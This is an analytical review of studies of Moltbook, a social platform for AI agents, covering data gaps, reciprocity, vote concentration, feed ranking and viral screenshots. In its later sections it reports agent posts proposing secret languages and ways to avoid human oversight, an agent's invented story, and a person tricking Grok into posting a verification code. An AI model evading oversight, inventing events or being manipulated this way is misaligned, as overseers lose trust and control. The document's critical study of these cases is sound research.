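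In *Fast Response or Silence*, Eziz (2026) found that an early copy of the archive had a few hours of comments from 31 January, followed by 41.7 hours with none. The archive has 38,166 posts from the same interval, so the platform was active and the collector probably missed the comments.

A gap like this is easy to mistake for an event on the platform. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) describes a 44-hour shutdown that ended on 3 February and uses it to test a method for telling autonomous accounts from human-prompted ones. But the archive has a continuous run of comments from early on 2 February, and *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (Hou and Ji, 2026) uses posts downloaded through the API that same morning. The shutdown was therefore probably shorter than 44 hours, and some of the apparent inactivity in Li's data may be missing data.

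### How many posts go unanswered?

A study can count unanswered posts from the platform's own comment counts, without collecting any comments. In De Marzo and colleagues' data, 56% of posts had no comments by this measure. Zerhoudi and colleagues report 59.6% for the first six weeks. The figure from the Observatory Archive is 72%, perhaps because the archive saves many posts within minutes after they appear and can miss later updates to their comment counts.

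The archive gives a very different result, with 93.4% of posts appearing unanswered, if a post counts as answered only when the archive contains one of its comments. Lu and colleagues report almost the same figure, 93.5%, for their joined dataset. Their comments come from a different source, MoltNet, but they may have made the same mistake of treating missing comments as never written. MoltNet covers only January and February, according to Brach and colleagues' comparison of datasets. If so, every post from March would appear unanswered.

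There may also have been a mix-up between posts and comments. Li cites an early analysis in which over 93% of *comments* received no reply, which is a different quantity with nearly the same value. Either way, the figure matters to Lu and colleagues' argument. They describe the platform as a set of parallel monologues and compare its "6.5% reply rate" with the critical mass of over 30% needed for a norm to spread in their model.

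Other disagreements arise because the studies use different denominators. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 85.6% of threads are flat, meaning that no comment receives a reply, while De Marzo and colleagues found that 13.2% are. The first figure covers every thread with at least one comment, including single-comment threads, which are always flat. The second covers only threads with at least 25 comments.

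Results also depend on which communities a study samples. Eziz found that 9.6% of comments received a direct reply during the first week. The rate was 11% in general and social submolts, which supplied 85% of the comments, and about 2% elsewhere. A crawler that missed the largest submolt would make agents look far less responsive, even if it captured all of the others.

Some individual papers contain conflicting numbers. Zerhoudi and colleagues give the vocabulary overlap between comments and the posts they answer as 0.69% in one passage and 3.2% in another. Lu and colleagues report an average discussion group size of 9.93 accounts in their main comparison and 5.21 in a later check, both before removing suspected bots.

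### Reciprocity as a test case

Reciprocity, the share of directed ties that are returned, is a useful test because several studies report it along with the counts behind it. However often A comments on B, that counts as one tie, and a mutual pair has ties in both directions. Hou and Ji give the standard formula, which amounts to

reciprocity = 2 × mutual pairs / directed ties.

The factor of 2 is there because each mutual pair contains two returned ties.

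| Study | Mutual pairs | Directed ties | Reported | Recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zerhoudi and colleagues | 18,855 | 1,151,825 | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| Gautam and colleagues | 1,774 | 127,238 | 5.85% | 2.8% |
| Eziz | 1,621 | 164,051 | 1.0% | 2.0% |

The counts from Gautam and colleagues don't yield 5.85% under any of the usual definitions, so that figure is probably an error or comes from a different version of the network.

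Eziz reports a lower number because he divides mutual pairs by *connected pairs*, counting each mutual pair once. There are 162,430 connected pairs, and adding the second tie of each mutual pair gives the 164,051 ties in the table. Even the converted figure is not fully comparable, because Eziz looks for returned comments only within a single thread. If A comments on B's post and B later comments on A's post, he doesn't count it as an exchange. Li says that reciprocity among autonomous agents is 23 times lower than in human networks, which would put it at about 1% if the human figure is between 20% and 25%.

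Recomputed with a single formula, the three reciprocity values fall between 2% and 3.3%, much closer together than the published ones. All three are probably too low, though. As with Twitter's free feed, a crawler that records each tie independently with probability *q* measures only *q* times the true reciprocity.

Dividing by *q* corrects for this only if comments are lost at random, and the Observatory Archive's losses probably were not random. The archive has about 11% as many ties as the Passau corpus, which has far more comments and a reciprocity of 3.3%. If the archive's ties were a random 11% of the same network, its reciprocity would be about 0.4%, but its counts give 2.8%. If its *q* were 23.8%, the share of commented posts for which it has any comments, the correction would raise that 2.8% to 12%, far above the Passau figure. The archive may have caught more of the activity among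 accounts that regularly meet. It also covers five more weeks, which gave agents more time to return a comment.

Spam can lower reciprocity even in complete data. In a hypothetical network of 1,000 directed ties, 100 mutual pairs give a reciprocity of 20%. If one automated account then comments once on a post by each of 4,000 other accounts and none of them comments back, reciprocity falls to 200 / 5,000, or 4%, although no other account has changed its behaviour. If it instead leaves all 4,000 comments on one post, it adds only one tie and barely changes reciprocity. Removing spam can therefore change a study's comment count and its reciprocity by very different amounts.

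### Comparisons with Reddit and Twitter

Zerhoudi and colleagues compare their 3.3% with "22–60% on human platforms". The 22% comes from a 2010 Twitter study by Kwak and colleagues, which measured whether users followed each other. Following someone back takes one click and creates a lasting link, whereas commenting back requires coming across something the other account has written. The formula may also differ. If 22% is the share of connected pairs that are mutual, the share of ties that are reciprocated is 2 × 0.22 / 1.22, or 36%. The 30–60% comes from a 2018 paper by Kumar and colleagues, and Zerhoudi and colleagues do not explain how it was calculated.

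Hou and Ji's comparison has a similar problem, because they took their figures for human networks from six papers published between 2006 and 2017, on subjects including microblogs, an online world and several Wikipedias. They concluded that Moltbook has unusually high clustering, meaning that two accounts linked to the same third account are often linked to each other, forming a triangle. Lu and colleagues concluded that triangle closure is unusually weak on Moltbook. The two findings are compatible because Lu and colleagues count a triangle as closed only if the three accounts also formed a discussion group of exactly three.

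Eziz made a better comparison by applying the same calculation to both platforms, using 9,878 comments from six subreddits on programming, data science and AI, collected in the same week as his Moltbook data. On Reddit, 36.2% of comments received a direct reply, compared with 9.6% on Moltbook. The subreddits are not typical of Reddit, but matching the topics more closely would probably widen the gap, since the reply rate in Moltbook's technical submolts was only 1.7%. The Reddit data also covered just five days, which left less time for late replies. Eziz also tried to match similar threads across the platforms, but the matched Moltbook threads contained only 22 replies, too few to support a conclusion.

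Di Ciocco and colleagues compared six months of Moltbook with Reddit from January to July 2008, just after Reddit began letting users create their own communities. They looked at every pattern of comments that can connect three accounts. Patterns with a mutual exchange were more common on Reddit. On Moltbook, the most overrepresented pattern was one account commenting on two others that didn't comment back or on each other. A few accounts could produce much of this difference, because an account that comments on 10,000 others can create almost 50 million such patterns. Still, the result is consistent with the reply rates.

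Moltbook's lower reciprocity therefore looks real. Missing data alone would turn 22% into 3.3% only if Zerhoudi and colleagues had captured about 15% of ties, which seems too low for a corpus of 6.7 million comments. Multiples such as "23-fold" are much less reliable because they depend on the choice of human network and definition.

Di Ciocco and colleagues also compared what communities write about on Moltbook and early Reddit. They converted post titles into vectors, lists of numbers that are close together when texts have similar meanings. The average distance between two communities was 0.662 on Reddit and 0.615 on Moltbook, so Moltbook's communities are somewhat more alike. The distance between a community's name and its content was 0.461 on Reddit and 0.552 on Moltbook, where it grew over time.

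Reddit and Moltbook differed most clearly in communities that shared many commenters. On Reddit, these communities had an average similarity of 0.609, compared with 0.344 when the researchers shuffled the communities at random. On Moltbook, the figures were 0.426 and 0.347. Agents' choice of forums is therefore only loosely related to topic. The researchers used the same procedure for both platforms, but the Reddit data came from 2008, when the site was young and the internet was different, so a comparison with today's Reddit might give other results.

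De Marzo and colleagues emphasise that on both platforms, a few posts attract enormous discussions while most attract few comments. They describe this with a power law, in which the share of posts with *x* comments is proportional to *x* raised to the power −α. During the launch, α was about 2.0, not far from the 1.7 to 1.9 that earlier research found on Reddit. Over eight months, α was 2.2, and a lognormal curve fitted better than a power law. A study that stopped in February would have reported a closer resemblance to Reddit than the longer record supports. Such lopsided distributions are also weak evidence that agents behave like people, since a feed that favours popular posts can produce them whether its users are agents or people.

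On human platforms, discussions that are deep for their size tend to be narrow. De Marzo and colleagues found almost the same inverse relationship among agents on Moltbook, but this apparent similarity, too, has a different cause there. Moltbook threads barely got deeper as they grew. A discussion with ten times as many comments was about 13 times as wide but only 1.3 times as deep.

The finding that attention declines over time is more reliable. On Twitter, a conversation's growth rate is roughly inversely proportional to its age, so it grows about a tenth as fast after ten hours as after one. De Marzo and colleagues fitted an exponent for Moltbook that implies a steeper fall, to about a seventeenth, but they found the same pattern in all seven monthly groups of posts they checked. Their Moltbook result covers only posts with fewer than 100 comments, because they excluded the rest to be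 sure of having complete discussions. The excluded posts are 0.5% of all posts but have 62% of all comments.

The most persistent difference De Marzo and colleagues found between Moltbook and Reddit concerns votes. A post with ten times as many comments has about ten times as many upvotes on Reddit, but only about six times as many on Moltbook. They tested whether downvotes, the age of the post, the author's standing or contentious topics could explain this, and the gap remained in every subset of the data. However, the Reddit figure comes from earlier research, and many of Reddit's votes probably come from people who read without commenting. Moltbook's human readers cannot vote, so the gap may partly reflect who can vote on each site.

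## How does ranking by engagement change what is seen and what is written?

Because agents read the feed before they write, ranking affects which posts and comments exist as well as which ones people see. A researcher with a complete crawl can ignore the rankings when choosing what to read, but the crawl still contains what agents wrote in response to the posts ranked highly in their feeds.

### How the feeds work

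Agents can request posts in four orders, which *We sent an undercover agent to lurk on Moltbook* lists as hot, new, top and rising. "New" puts the latest post first. The other names come from Reddit, where "top" ranks posts by votes, "rising" favours recent posts that are gaining votes quickly, and "hot" balances votes against age. In the version of the hot rule that Reddit published, a post's score is

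log₁₀(upvotes − downvotes) + posting time in seconds / 45,000.

Since 45,000 seconds is 12.5 hours, a post needs ten times as many net votes to tie with one that appeared 12.5 hours later. Even very popular posts should therefore drop in the ranking within a few days.

*Turning Moltbook Into a Global Botnet Map*, a report by security researchers at Zenity Labs, describes Moltbook posts that stayed at the top of the "Hot" feed for over 17 days. Moltbook's public code refers to a Reddit-style ranking rule, but with Reddit's parameters a 17-day-old post would need more than 10³² times as many votes as a new one to rank equally. The live site must have been using a different rule, or a broken one. Zenity Labs estimated that a new post would need about 1,100 upvotes to reach the top ten, which suggests that the feed ranked posts mostly by votes and hardly discounted them for age. The data that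 Zerhoudi and colleagues collected include a "hot_score" field, so it may be possible to reconstruct the rule.

At the time, the platform's checklist had agents request the 15 newest posts from their own subscriptions, the 15 newest from the whole site, and the ten hottest. The first two lists were nearly identical because a few large submolts dominated both. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026) found that ten submolts had 87.5% of all posts. New posts also disappeared quickly, with Zenity Labs' estimates ranging from under a minute, during floods of cryptocurrency spam, to ten minutes.

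An agent that checks the site every 30 minutes has a 1 in 30 chance of seeing a post that stays on the list of new posts for one minute, and a 1 in 3 chance if it stays for ten. The same agent sees a top-ten "Hot" post on every visit. If agents upvote one in every hundred posts they read, regardless of quality, the "Hot" post would collect three to thirty times as many upvotes as the new one in one round of visits, which would help it stay in the top ten.

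An agent that visits every half hour for 17 days would receive the same "Hot" post 816 times. Zenity Labs suggests that these repeat visits explain why some posts show between 43,000 and 113,000 comments. Spam bots are another likely cause. The number of comments is therefore much higher than the number of agents involved. Mukherjee and colleagues collected 2,489 direct comments from 895 accounts on the most commented post in their data.

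Upvotes don't build up in the same way, because a second upvote from the same agent cancels the first. An agent that upvoted a post on every visit would leave one vote after an odd number of visits and none after an even number.

### How concentrated are the votes?

In *Toward AI Agent Behavior Research*, Wang, Luo and Bai (2026) analysed 70,033 Moltbook posts from the first few days after the launch, and found that the top 10% of posts received 96.64% of the 1.71 million upvotes. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of AI Agent Communities*, cite this figure as a finding about Moltbook in general.

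Upvotes are less concentrated in later and larger datasets. Researchers usually measure this concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every post has the same number of upvotes and close to 1 when a single post has them all. Wang, Luo and Bai's study reports a Gini coefficient for upvotes, as do *When AI Agents Teach Each Other* (2026), *Let There Be Claws* (Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues, 2026) and a study by Zerhoudi and colleagues.

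| Study | Posts | Upvotes counted per | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 70,033 | Post | 0.982 |
| Zerhoudi and colleagues | 1,312,238 | Post | 0.776 or 0.779 |
| *When AI Agents Teach Each Other* | 28,683 | Post | 0.68 |
| Price and colleagues | 20,040 | Account | 0.992 |
| Zerhoudi and colleagues | 1,312,238 | Account | 0.901 or 0.931 |

Two rows have two values each because Zerhoudi and colleagues give one figure in their text and another in a caption. For karma, the text gives 0.966 and the caption 0.935. The differences are too small to affect the conclusion that votes are very unequal, but the figures are not reliable to three decimal places.

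More seriously, the launch-week upvote counts may be inflated. The accounts in Price and colleagues' small sample had more than four million upvotes in total, while all 1.3 million posts in Zerhoudi and colleagues' data had only 3.2 million. One post in the small sample had 886,840 upvotes, almost five times the number of accounts that had ever posted or commented by October. The highest count in the larger dataset was 7,858. The platform probably deleted posts or corrected votes between the two crawls, so the extreme concentration at launch may come largely from inflated counts. When Price and colleagues left out the 16 accounts with the most upvotes, their Gini coefficient fell from 0.992 to 0.837.

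Their sample probably also favoured popular posts. It contains less than a tenth of the posts that Brach and colleagues found for almost the same dates, and 93% of its posts had at least one comment, compared with 40.4% in Zerhoudi and colleagues' data. Some of that gap is real, since posts got more comments early in the site's history. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) divides that history into three phases, and the median number of comments per post fell to zero only in the last.

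Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 53.9% of posts had no upvotes. Many of these were probably never meant for a reader. *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that 57.2% of the posts in its data from January and February were automated messages claiming units of a token called mbc-20. On 9 February the share was 96%.

Wang and colleagues attribute the concentration to the agents' similarity. If agents judge posts by similar criteria, they may independently choose the same ones. But agents that all receive the same ten posts will also vote for the same ones, even if their criteria differ. The upvote totals alone cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

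Estimated concentration is lower when measured by comments. In *No Human's Land*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) removed 2,363 spam accounts, which had written 84.7% of the comments in their data. Of the remaining comments, the top 10% of posts received 43.4% in the first few days and 54.6% in the following week. These shares may be too low, because the researchers had complete threads only for posts with fewer than 300 comments.

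The same study compared Moltbook with Reddit when each was ten days old. The Gini coefficient for the attention accounts received was 0.77 on Moltbook and 0.64 on Reddit, which took between one and six months to reach Moltbook's level. Age may be the wrong basis for comparison, though, because an agent on a half-hour timer makes 480 visits in ten days.

Popularity seemed to attract more attention, but less than proportionally. An account with ten times as many past commenters as another gained new commenters about six times as fast. Part of this advantage could come from popular accounts posting more often or writing better posts.

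Accounts that arrived early also received more upvotes, though it is hard to tell why. Price and colleagues divided accounts into four equal groups by the date of their first post. The earliest group averaged 1,692 upvotes per account, with a median of 21, and the latest averaged 1.9, with a median of 1. The early accounts had more time to collect votes and faced less competition. Price and colleagues acknowledge that these accounts may also have had more skilled operators or help from the platform.

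### Do votes track quality?

Zerhoudi and colleagues argue that votes on Moltbook are a weak indicator of content. The correlation between a post's upvotes and its word count is 0.063, so length accounts for about 0.4% of the variation in votes. The correlation between upvotes and the number of comments is 0.317, so comments account for about 10%.

The first figure understates the importance of length, because a few posts with thousands of votes can dominate a correlation. In the same data, only 16.6% of posts with ten words or fewer got any response, compared with 84.8% of posts with 500 words or more. *When AI Agents Teach Each Other* found that short, medium and long posts averaged 3.0, 10.6 and 15.8 upvotes, but the three length groups account for only about 7% of the variation.

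Length is also a poor measure of quality. A better test would compare vote counts with ratings from people who can't see the votes. The available correlations show that votes depend only weakly on length, which doesn't mean that agents vote at random.

The link between votes and comments is easier to explain, because a post that more agents read will tend to collect more of both, even if the readers don't care about quality. Zerhoudi and colleagues suggest a feedback loop in which early votes raise a post's position, which brings comments and then more votes. They also describe commenting and voting as "completely decoupled", which is too strong given the correlation they report. *How do AI agents talk about science and research?* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.64 among posts and comments about science. Sentiment was almost uncorrelated with upvotes (0.03).

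Karma is even harder to interpret. The account with the most karma in Zerhoudi and colleagues' data had about 235,000 points and only four posts. No post in the data has more than 7,858 upvotes, so upvotes on those four posts could account for at most 31,432 points. The rest may have come from comments, deleted posts, inflated votes or a direct change by the platform. Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that the karma was "externally allocated", but their data cannot rule out the other explanations. Feng and colleagues report karma scores of up to 14.6 million in an earlier dataset, which suggests that the platform later revised some scores. A study that uses karma to identify respected agents could be selecting accounts that gained karma from an early fault.

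### Do early bursts of activity help a post?

Mukherjee and colleagues tried to measure how much coordinated activity helps a post. They looked for posts that at least five accounts commented on or upvoted within a ten-minute window soon after the post appeared, and compared each one with others from the same submolt and about the same time. Over the first five days, the posts with coordinated activity received about 6.1 times as many comments and upvotes. They also appeared in about 3.4 times as many of the feeds the crawler had saved.

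The first result is nearly true by definition. Posts chosen because they had at least five early reactions will have more early reactions than posts chosen without that condition. On a site where the median first comment arrives within a minute, five accounts can easily respond to the same post within ten minutes without coordinating.

The result for exposure doesn't have this flaw, but cause and effect could be reversed, because a post near the top of a feed reaches many agents that wake on timers, and its position could produce the burst. Exposure was also measured from only 31 feeds, which the crawler saved over 30 days. They contain 3,100 post appearances in total, so at least 94% of the 57,465 posts never appeared in any of them. A post that rose and fell between two saved feeds would count as never having been visible.

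The paper also leaves unclear which posts the comparison covers. In one place it defines coordination by bursts of activity alone, but elsewhere it also requires the platform to have marked the post as spam. If the second definition applies, the result may not extend to ordinary posts. The study shows that bursts are associated with visibility, but not how much visibility a burst adds.

### Experiments on people

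In an experiment on people, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social Influence Bias*, gave randomly chosen comments on a news-sharing site an upvote as soon as they appeared. The next reader was 32% more likely to upvote those comments than untouched ones, and their final scores were 25% higher on average. Because the upvotes were assigned at random, quality cannot explain the difference. A random downvote had no lasting effect on average because other readers corrected it.

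*Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) tested the effect of rankings. About 14,000 people listened to songs by unknown bands and could download the ones they liked. Some saw only the names of the songs and bands. The others joined one of eight separate "worlds" and also saw how often earlier participants in that world had downloaded each song.

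Downloads were more unequal in these worlds than in the independent group, and the hits differed from one world to another. Both effects were stronger when the site listed songs in order of popularity instead of in a random grid. Quality still mattered, since the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but most songs' success was hard to predict.

Moltbook is like one of those worlds. If a theme became popular there because a few early posts got votes by chance, a second launch with the same agents might have produced a different theme. Researchers can't estimate how likely that is by collecting more posts from the same site, because later posts all follow the same early accidents.

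These experiments don't show how large the effect is for agents. A language model might give more weight to a visible vote count than a person would, or ignore it. Position probably matters more on Moltbook than on a site for people, because an agent that requests ten posts sees only those ten unless it makes another request. Researchers could test both effects by giving agents copies of a feed with the vote counts or the order of posts changed at random.

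### Do agents respond to upvotes?

Votes could also change what an agent does next. Feng and colleagues conclude that agents "respond strongly to social rewards". For each of about 45,000 agents, they found the highest-scoring post and calculated what share of the agent's posts came after it. They interpret a share above 50% as a sign that the agent posted more after its success. The average share fell from about 60% among agents with the most karma to about 35% near the middle of the ranking.

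Half is the wrong benchmark, however. Suppose votes have no effect and an agent's best post is equally likely to be any of its *n* posts. On average, (*n* − 1)/2 posts come after it, which is a share of

(*n* − 1) / (2*n*).

The percentage expected by chance is 33% for an agent with three posts, 45% for one with ten, and almost 50% for one with hundreds. Feng and colleagues note that agents with very low karma have few posts, so a decline towards 35% is roughly what chance would produce.

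The 60% at the top is higher than expected by chance, but there are simpler explanations than a response to votes. If posts collected more votes during the launch than later, an agent's best post would tend to be an early one, and most of its other posts would come after it. Token messages could have the same effect, because an agent that wrote a few popular posts in the first week and then published hundreds of automated messages would seem to have been encouraged by its early success.

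Feng and colleagues also report that 71% of 9,214 agents moved away from their profile descriptions after their best post. This result has no comparison group either, and agents' writing drifts from their profiles over time anyway. In the same paper, average similarity to the profile fell from 0.509 on an agent's first day to 0.476 by its seventh.

Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, used a stronger test and found no measurable effect. They divided each agent's history into groups of ten posts and, in each group, picked the three posts with the highest net votes and the three with the lowest. They then checked whether the agent's next ten posts were closer in meaning to the successful three and further from the unsuccessful three. For a baseline, they shuffled the votes within each group and repeated the calculation. The real and shuffled results almost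 completely overlapped, and a second version of the test, based on wording instead of meaning, had the same result.

The two studies measured different things, so both findings could be true. An agent might post more often after a success without changing its subject. The samples also differ. The second test included only agents with at least 20 posts, whereas the median agent in *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* wrote three. Agents that post that much may be more likely to follow fixed scripts, which would limit the effect of votes.

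The second test could also miss a real effect. More than half of Moltbook's posts have no upvotes, so in many groups of ten the "successful" and "unsuccessful" posts may differ by only a vote or two, or not at all. Votes may also arrive too late to affect what an agent writes next, because an agent that posts every few minutes can finish its next ten posts before most of the votes on the last ten come in. An agent that never requests its own vote counts cannot respond to them.

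Li, Li and Zhou also tested whether agents' posts became more like the posts they had commented on. They compared the 20 posts an agent wrote before each comment with the 20 it wrote after, using random posts from the same day as a baseline. Again they found no difference, which is evidence against the idea that a popular post steers the later posts of everyone who comments on it. But the test would miss a theme that spread through the whole feed, because the random posts from that day would share it. It also does not cover agents that read a post without commenting.

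Ranking therefore has a clearer effect on where comments and votes go than on what agents post about. It is still unknown whether upvotes make agents post more often. Feng and colleagues' data could help answer this if researchers removed the token messages and compared each post's votes only with those of other posts from the same day.

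## How do people outside the platform decide which posts become evidence?

By 31 January, Moltbook had at least 44,376 posts, the number Jiang and colleagues collected from its first days. Most people who formed an opinion of the site that weekend had seen only a few of them, as screenshots on X or quotations in the news.

Many of the screenshots that spread were about agents hiding from people. Platformer describes a post in which an agent complained that "the humans are screenshotting us", after which other agents proposed a private language. The post Karpathy called "takeoff-adjacent" was a request for spaces that humans couldn't observe. Reason (2026) quotes a New York Post headline, "Bots are plotting humanity's downfall", and the headline of Live Science's *What is Moltbook?* mentioned a threatened "total purge" of humanity. But the most upvoted post on the site on 30 January was an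 agent's account of a coding task it had handled well.

### A hand-picked collection

That detail comes from *Best Of Moltbook*, which Scott Alexander published on Astral Codex Ten two days after the launch. He introduced the posts as his favourites, not as typical ones. In one post an agent describes being switched to a different model, and in another an agent has adopted an error as a pet. Alexander wrote that agents had begun forming "micronations and cultures" within twelve hours. He found the site surprising even though he knew of earlier experiments in which models talked to each other.

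His main evidence that the content was genuine was that he asked his own agent to take part, and its comments resembled the others. This shows that an agent can produce such comments without a person composing them, and Platformer later cited it as a reason to think that agents wrote much of the site. But the test involved only one agent, writing comments at its operator's request, so it is better evidence for the authenticity of ordinary comments than for that of the striking posts in the collection.

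Alexander himself made a similar point, warning that "any particularly interesting post might be human-initiated". He also checked one agent's story about something that had supposedly happened the year before, when OpenClaw had barely been released. He was sceptical until he found an eight-month-old Reddit comment that supported the story and gave the assistant the same name. He still couldn't tell how the agent knew about the event, or whether its operator had suggested the post.

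In his follow-up three days later, *Moltbook: After The First Weekend*, Alexander concluded that the site was "not too real yet". Agents had founded religions and political movements but rarely kept them going, and most projects had no supporters beyond the agent that proposed them. He guessed, "without conclusive evidence", that most of the exceptions depended on human guidance, a fixed prompt or unusual software.

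The way he judged authenticity may have favoured this conclusion. He thought some agents' replies to spammers were authentic because they were "sufficiently bad and vague", and he suspected a human had written a more targeted reply. He also rejected an operator's claim that his agent had started a spam campaign by itself after being told to save the environment, partly because no other OpenClaw agent had shown that much ability. He may have been right each time. But if competence counts as a sign of human involvement, the posts accepted as authentic will make agents look incompetent, whatever their ability.

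### What the checks found

Harlan Stewart, who works in communications at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, posted on X on 31 January that "a lot of the Moltbook stuff is fake". 9to5Mac's *‘Reddit for bots’ Moltbook (probably) isn’t being used to plot an AI uprising* reprints his statement. Stewart had checked the three most viral screenshots of agents discussing private communication. Two were "linked to human accounts marketing AI messaging apps", and the third showed "a post that doesn't exist".

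Several outlets then repeated this one check. Live Science, Reason and Fortune (2026) all cited the same three screenshots. 9to5Mac described them as the "more widely cited posts" and added that the hacker Jamieson O'Reilly agreed with Stewart. O'Reilly did suspect that people were behind some viral posts, but he hadn't investigated, according to Field's (2026) article for The Verge, *Humans are infiltrating the social network for AI bots*.

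Even if the three posts had been a random sample of viral posts, the true share of suspect posts could have been as low as 37%, because at that share, all three posts in a sample would still be suspect about one time in 20 (0.37³ ≈ 0.05). Stewart chose them for their theme and popularity, so the result is weak evidence about viral posts on other subjects. He was more moderate than the headlines, telling Huamani that the site's content was probably a mixture of human-written, AI-written and human-guided text.

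Platformer lists two more popular items that turned out to be fake: a post in which an agent seemed to reveal its operator's credit card details, and a supposed test for bots that required 10,000 clicks in under a second. Complex quotes Li's finding that none of six viral phenomena came from a clearly autonomous agent.

The word "fake" covered several different situations. If a post never appeared on the site, it is not evidence about agents. If an operator told an agent to propose a secret language, the post shows that the model will follow such an instruction. An agent that regularly works on its operator's messaging app might also bring up private messaging unprompted, because so many of its files discuss the topic.

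The post that Karpathy shared may be an example of this last kind. Its wording closely matches that of Eudaemon_0, an agent that campaigned for encrypted messaging between agents, and an X account in that agent's name told Karpathy it had written the post. Alexander's follow-up found that the agent's preferred messaging app was its operator's product. He saw this as a case of "excessive AI loyalty", perhaps with some direct human control. MIT Technology Review went further and reported that the post was "written by a human pretending to be a bot". Business Today's *Moltbook hype unravels* (2026) then turned this report about one post into a claim that humans wrote the platform's most dramatic posts. The operator's commercial interest is a good reason for suspicion but doesn't show that he wrote the post himself.

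Stewart's third screenshot is also in some doubt. He could only check what was on the site when he looked, and a deleted post would also have been missing. Reason wrote more cautiously that the post "may have never existed". A copy in one of the crawls would show that the post had existed, but the lack of a copy would prove little, because crawlers miss posts.

### Who gains from a striking post

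X shares advertising revenue with some users, who can therefore earn money directly from screenshots that attract attention. Field reports that when critics accused Karpathy of overhyping the site, he conceded that many posts were fakes "designed to convert attention into ad revenue sharing".

Other people had products to sell. Alexander's follow-up describes a group of agents that wanted technical fixes for their own limitations, and says many of them seemed to be advertising their operators' AI products. The messaging apps offered private communication between agents, which alarmed readers, so a post about it could both frighten people and promote a product.

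Speculators who held MOLT could also profit from dramatic coverage, whether or not they had a link to the site. MOLT is a memecoin, a cryptocurrency whose price depends mostly on how much attention it gets. It launched alongside the site and rose by more than 1,800% within a day. NDTV's *Moltbook Chaos Fuels 7,000% Surge In AI-Linked Memecoin* gives a much higher figure from CoinDesk, probably for a different period. According to DL News' *What is Moltbook?*, the token reached a market value of $93 million before falling 75%, and the outlet could not confirm any connection to Moltbook's team.

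Individual agents had memecoins too. An account called Shellraiser declared itself king and received 316,416 upvotes, which Alexander attributed to a flaw in the voting system. Its coin had a listed market value of $4.35 million, which he assumed was false.

People with something to gain don't have to write many posts to dominate the viral ones, as long as theirs are much more likely to go viral.

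### Does coverage produce more of what it covers?

News coverage might also change what agents write. Someone could read that agents are plotting against humans, set up an agent and tell it to write something similar, and the resulting post could become material for another article.

Some evidence supports parts of this loop. The Daily Dot reported on an X user who published screenshots of himself directing his bot to post a plan to "overthrow humanity", though he did it to show that people were behind such posts. Alexander searched X for operators who had revealed their prompts and found four, most of whose prompts amounted to "be crazy" or "go viral". He cautioned that the sample was small and that people who admit to their prompts may not be typical. Still, a model told to go viral will probably imitate posts that already have.

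Nobody seems to have measured how much of Moltbook's content this loop accounts for. The site's jump to a claimed 1.5 million agents during the coverage is weak evidence of it, since DL News cites a security firm's finding that a single bot had created over 500,000 fraudulent accounts. A theme can also spread without press coverage, because agents read popular posts in their feeds.

Researchers could separate the two effects by comparing the first posts of accounts that joined just before and just after the press began covering a theme. A second theme, equally popular on the site but ignored by the press, could be the control. If only the first theme became more common in newcomers' posts, press coverage would be the more likely cause.

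Coverage may also affect what agents post years later, by becoming part of their training data. Fortune compared the reaction to Moltbook with a 2017 panic over Facebook chatbots that had supposedly invented a secret language. Today's models were probably trained on those stories, so an agent that proposes a secret language may be repeating them.

### Research that searches for a theme

Researchers can select posts in a similar way when they search a dataset for a striking theme. For *Emergent Languages in Populations of Language Model Agents*, Beltoft, Brach and colleagues (2026) searched the Moltbook Files for posts that proposed new languages for agents. They used a set of rules to find about 6,000 matches, then a classifier to narrow these to 518. Of the 518, 166 aimed to save tokens (the units of text that models process), 106 proposed new natural languages, and 59 were about avoiding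 human oversight.

The paper shows that such posts exist and examines the languages they propose, finding, for example, that other models could learn them from their descriptions alone. It does not show how often agents write such posts. The Moltbook Files contain 232,000 posts, so 59 would be about one in 4,000, but that is the true rate only if the rules missed nothing and the classifier made no mistakes. Labelling a random sample of the posts that the rules rejected would show how many they had missed. Even then, the result would be a rate per post, and a few agents could have written many of the posts.

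The Moltbook Files covers the days when screenshots about secret languages were spreading on X and people were using the theme to sell messaging apps. Beltoft and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell how spontaneous the ideas were.

They also report that the model DeepSeek-3.2 judged the posts about avoiding oversight to be less aligned than those in the other categories. That is nearly true by definition, since proposing to avoid human oversight is a standard example of misaligned behaviour.

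### What one authentic post can prove

One authentic case is enough to refute a claim that agents never do something, however many posts it was picked from. Hand-picking is also a reasonable way to find hypotheses. Alexander connected the many posts about consciousness with Anthropic's finding that two copies of Claude, left to talk about anything, drifted towards "cosmic bliss". That finding doesn't depend on what Moltbook's operators asked for. He also based a test on a hand-picked post in which an agent proposed a strike for 1 March. He wrote that even a small strike would make him take the site more seriously.

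But a single case says very little about frequency. If each of *N* posts independently has probability *p* of showing some behaviour, the chance of at least one example is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

De Marzo and colleagues collected 4,189,979 posts. In a collection that large, a behaviour that occurs once in a million posts has a 98% chance of appearing at least once. Someone who searches all of it for an alarming example will therefore probably find one, whether the behaviour is common or extremely rare.

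The case also has to be authentic, and a screenshot alone can't establish that.

| What has to be true | Evidence for it | A case where it failed or was in doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The post appeared on the site | Its address and a copy saved at the time | Stewart's third screenshot |
| The account was what it claimed to be | Confirmation from its operator, and a date after the site fixed its database | A verified "Grok-1" account |
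| A model wrote the text | A log of what the model received and produced | The post that Karpathy shared |
| Nobody asked for the content | The instruction files and the operator's recent messages | The plan to "overthrow humanity" |
| The events it describes happened | An independent record | An agent's story of spending weeks on design decisions |

O'Reilly created the Grok-1 account by tricking xAI's chatbot Grok into posting the verification code on X. The platform's check therefore confirmed only that Grok's X account had posted the code. The last case in the table is from the follow-up by Alexander, who points out that no AI could spend weeks on such a problem and that agents of this kind had existed for only a few weeks. A model may well have written that post, but its story was invented.

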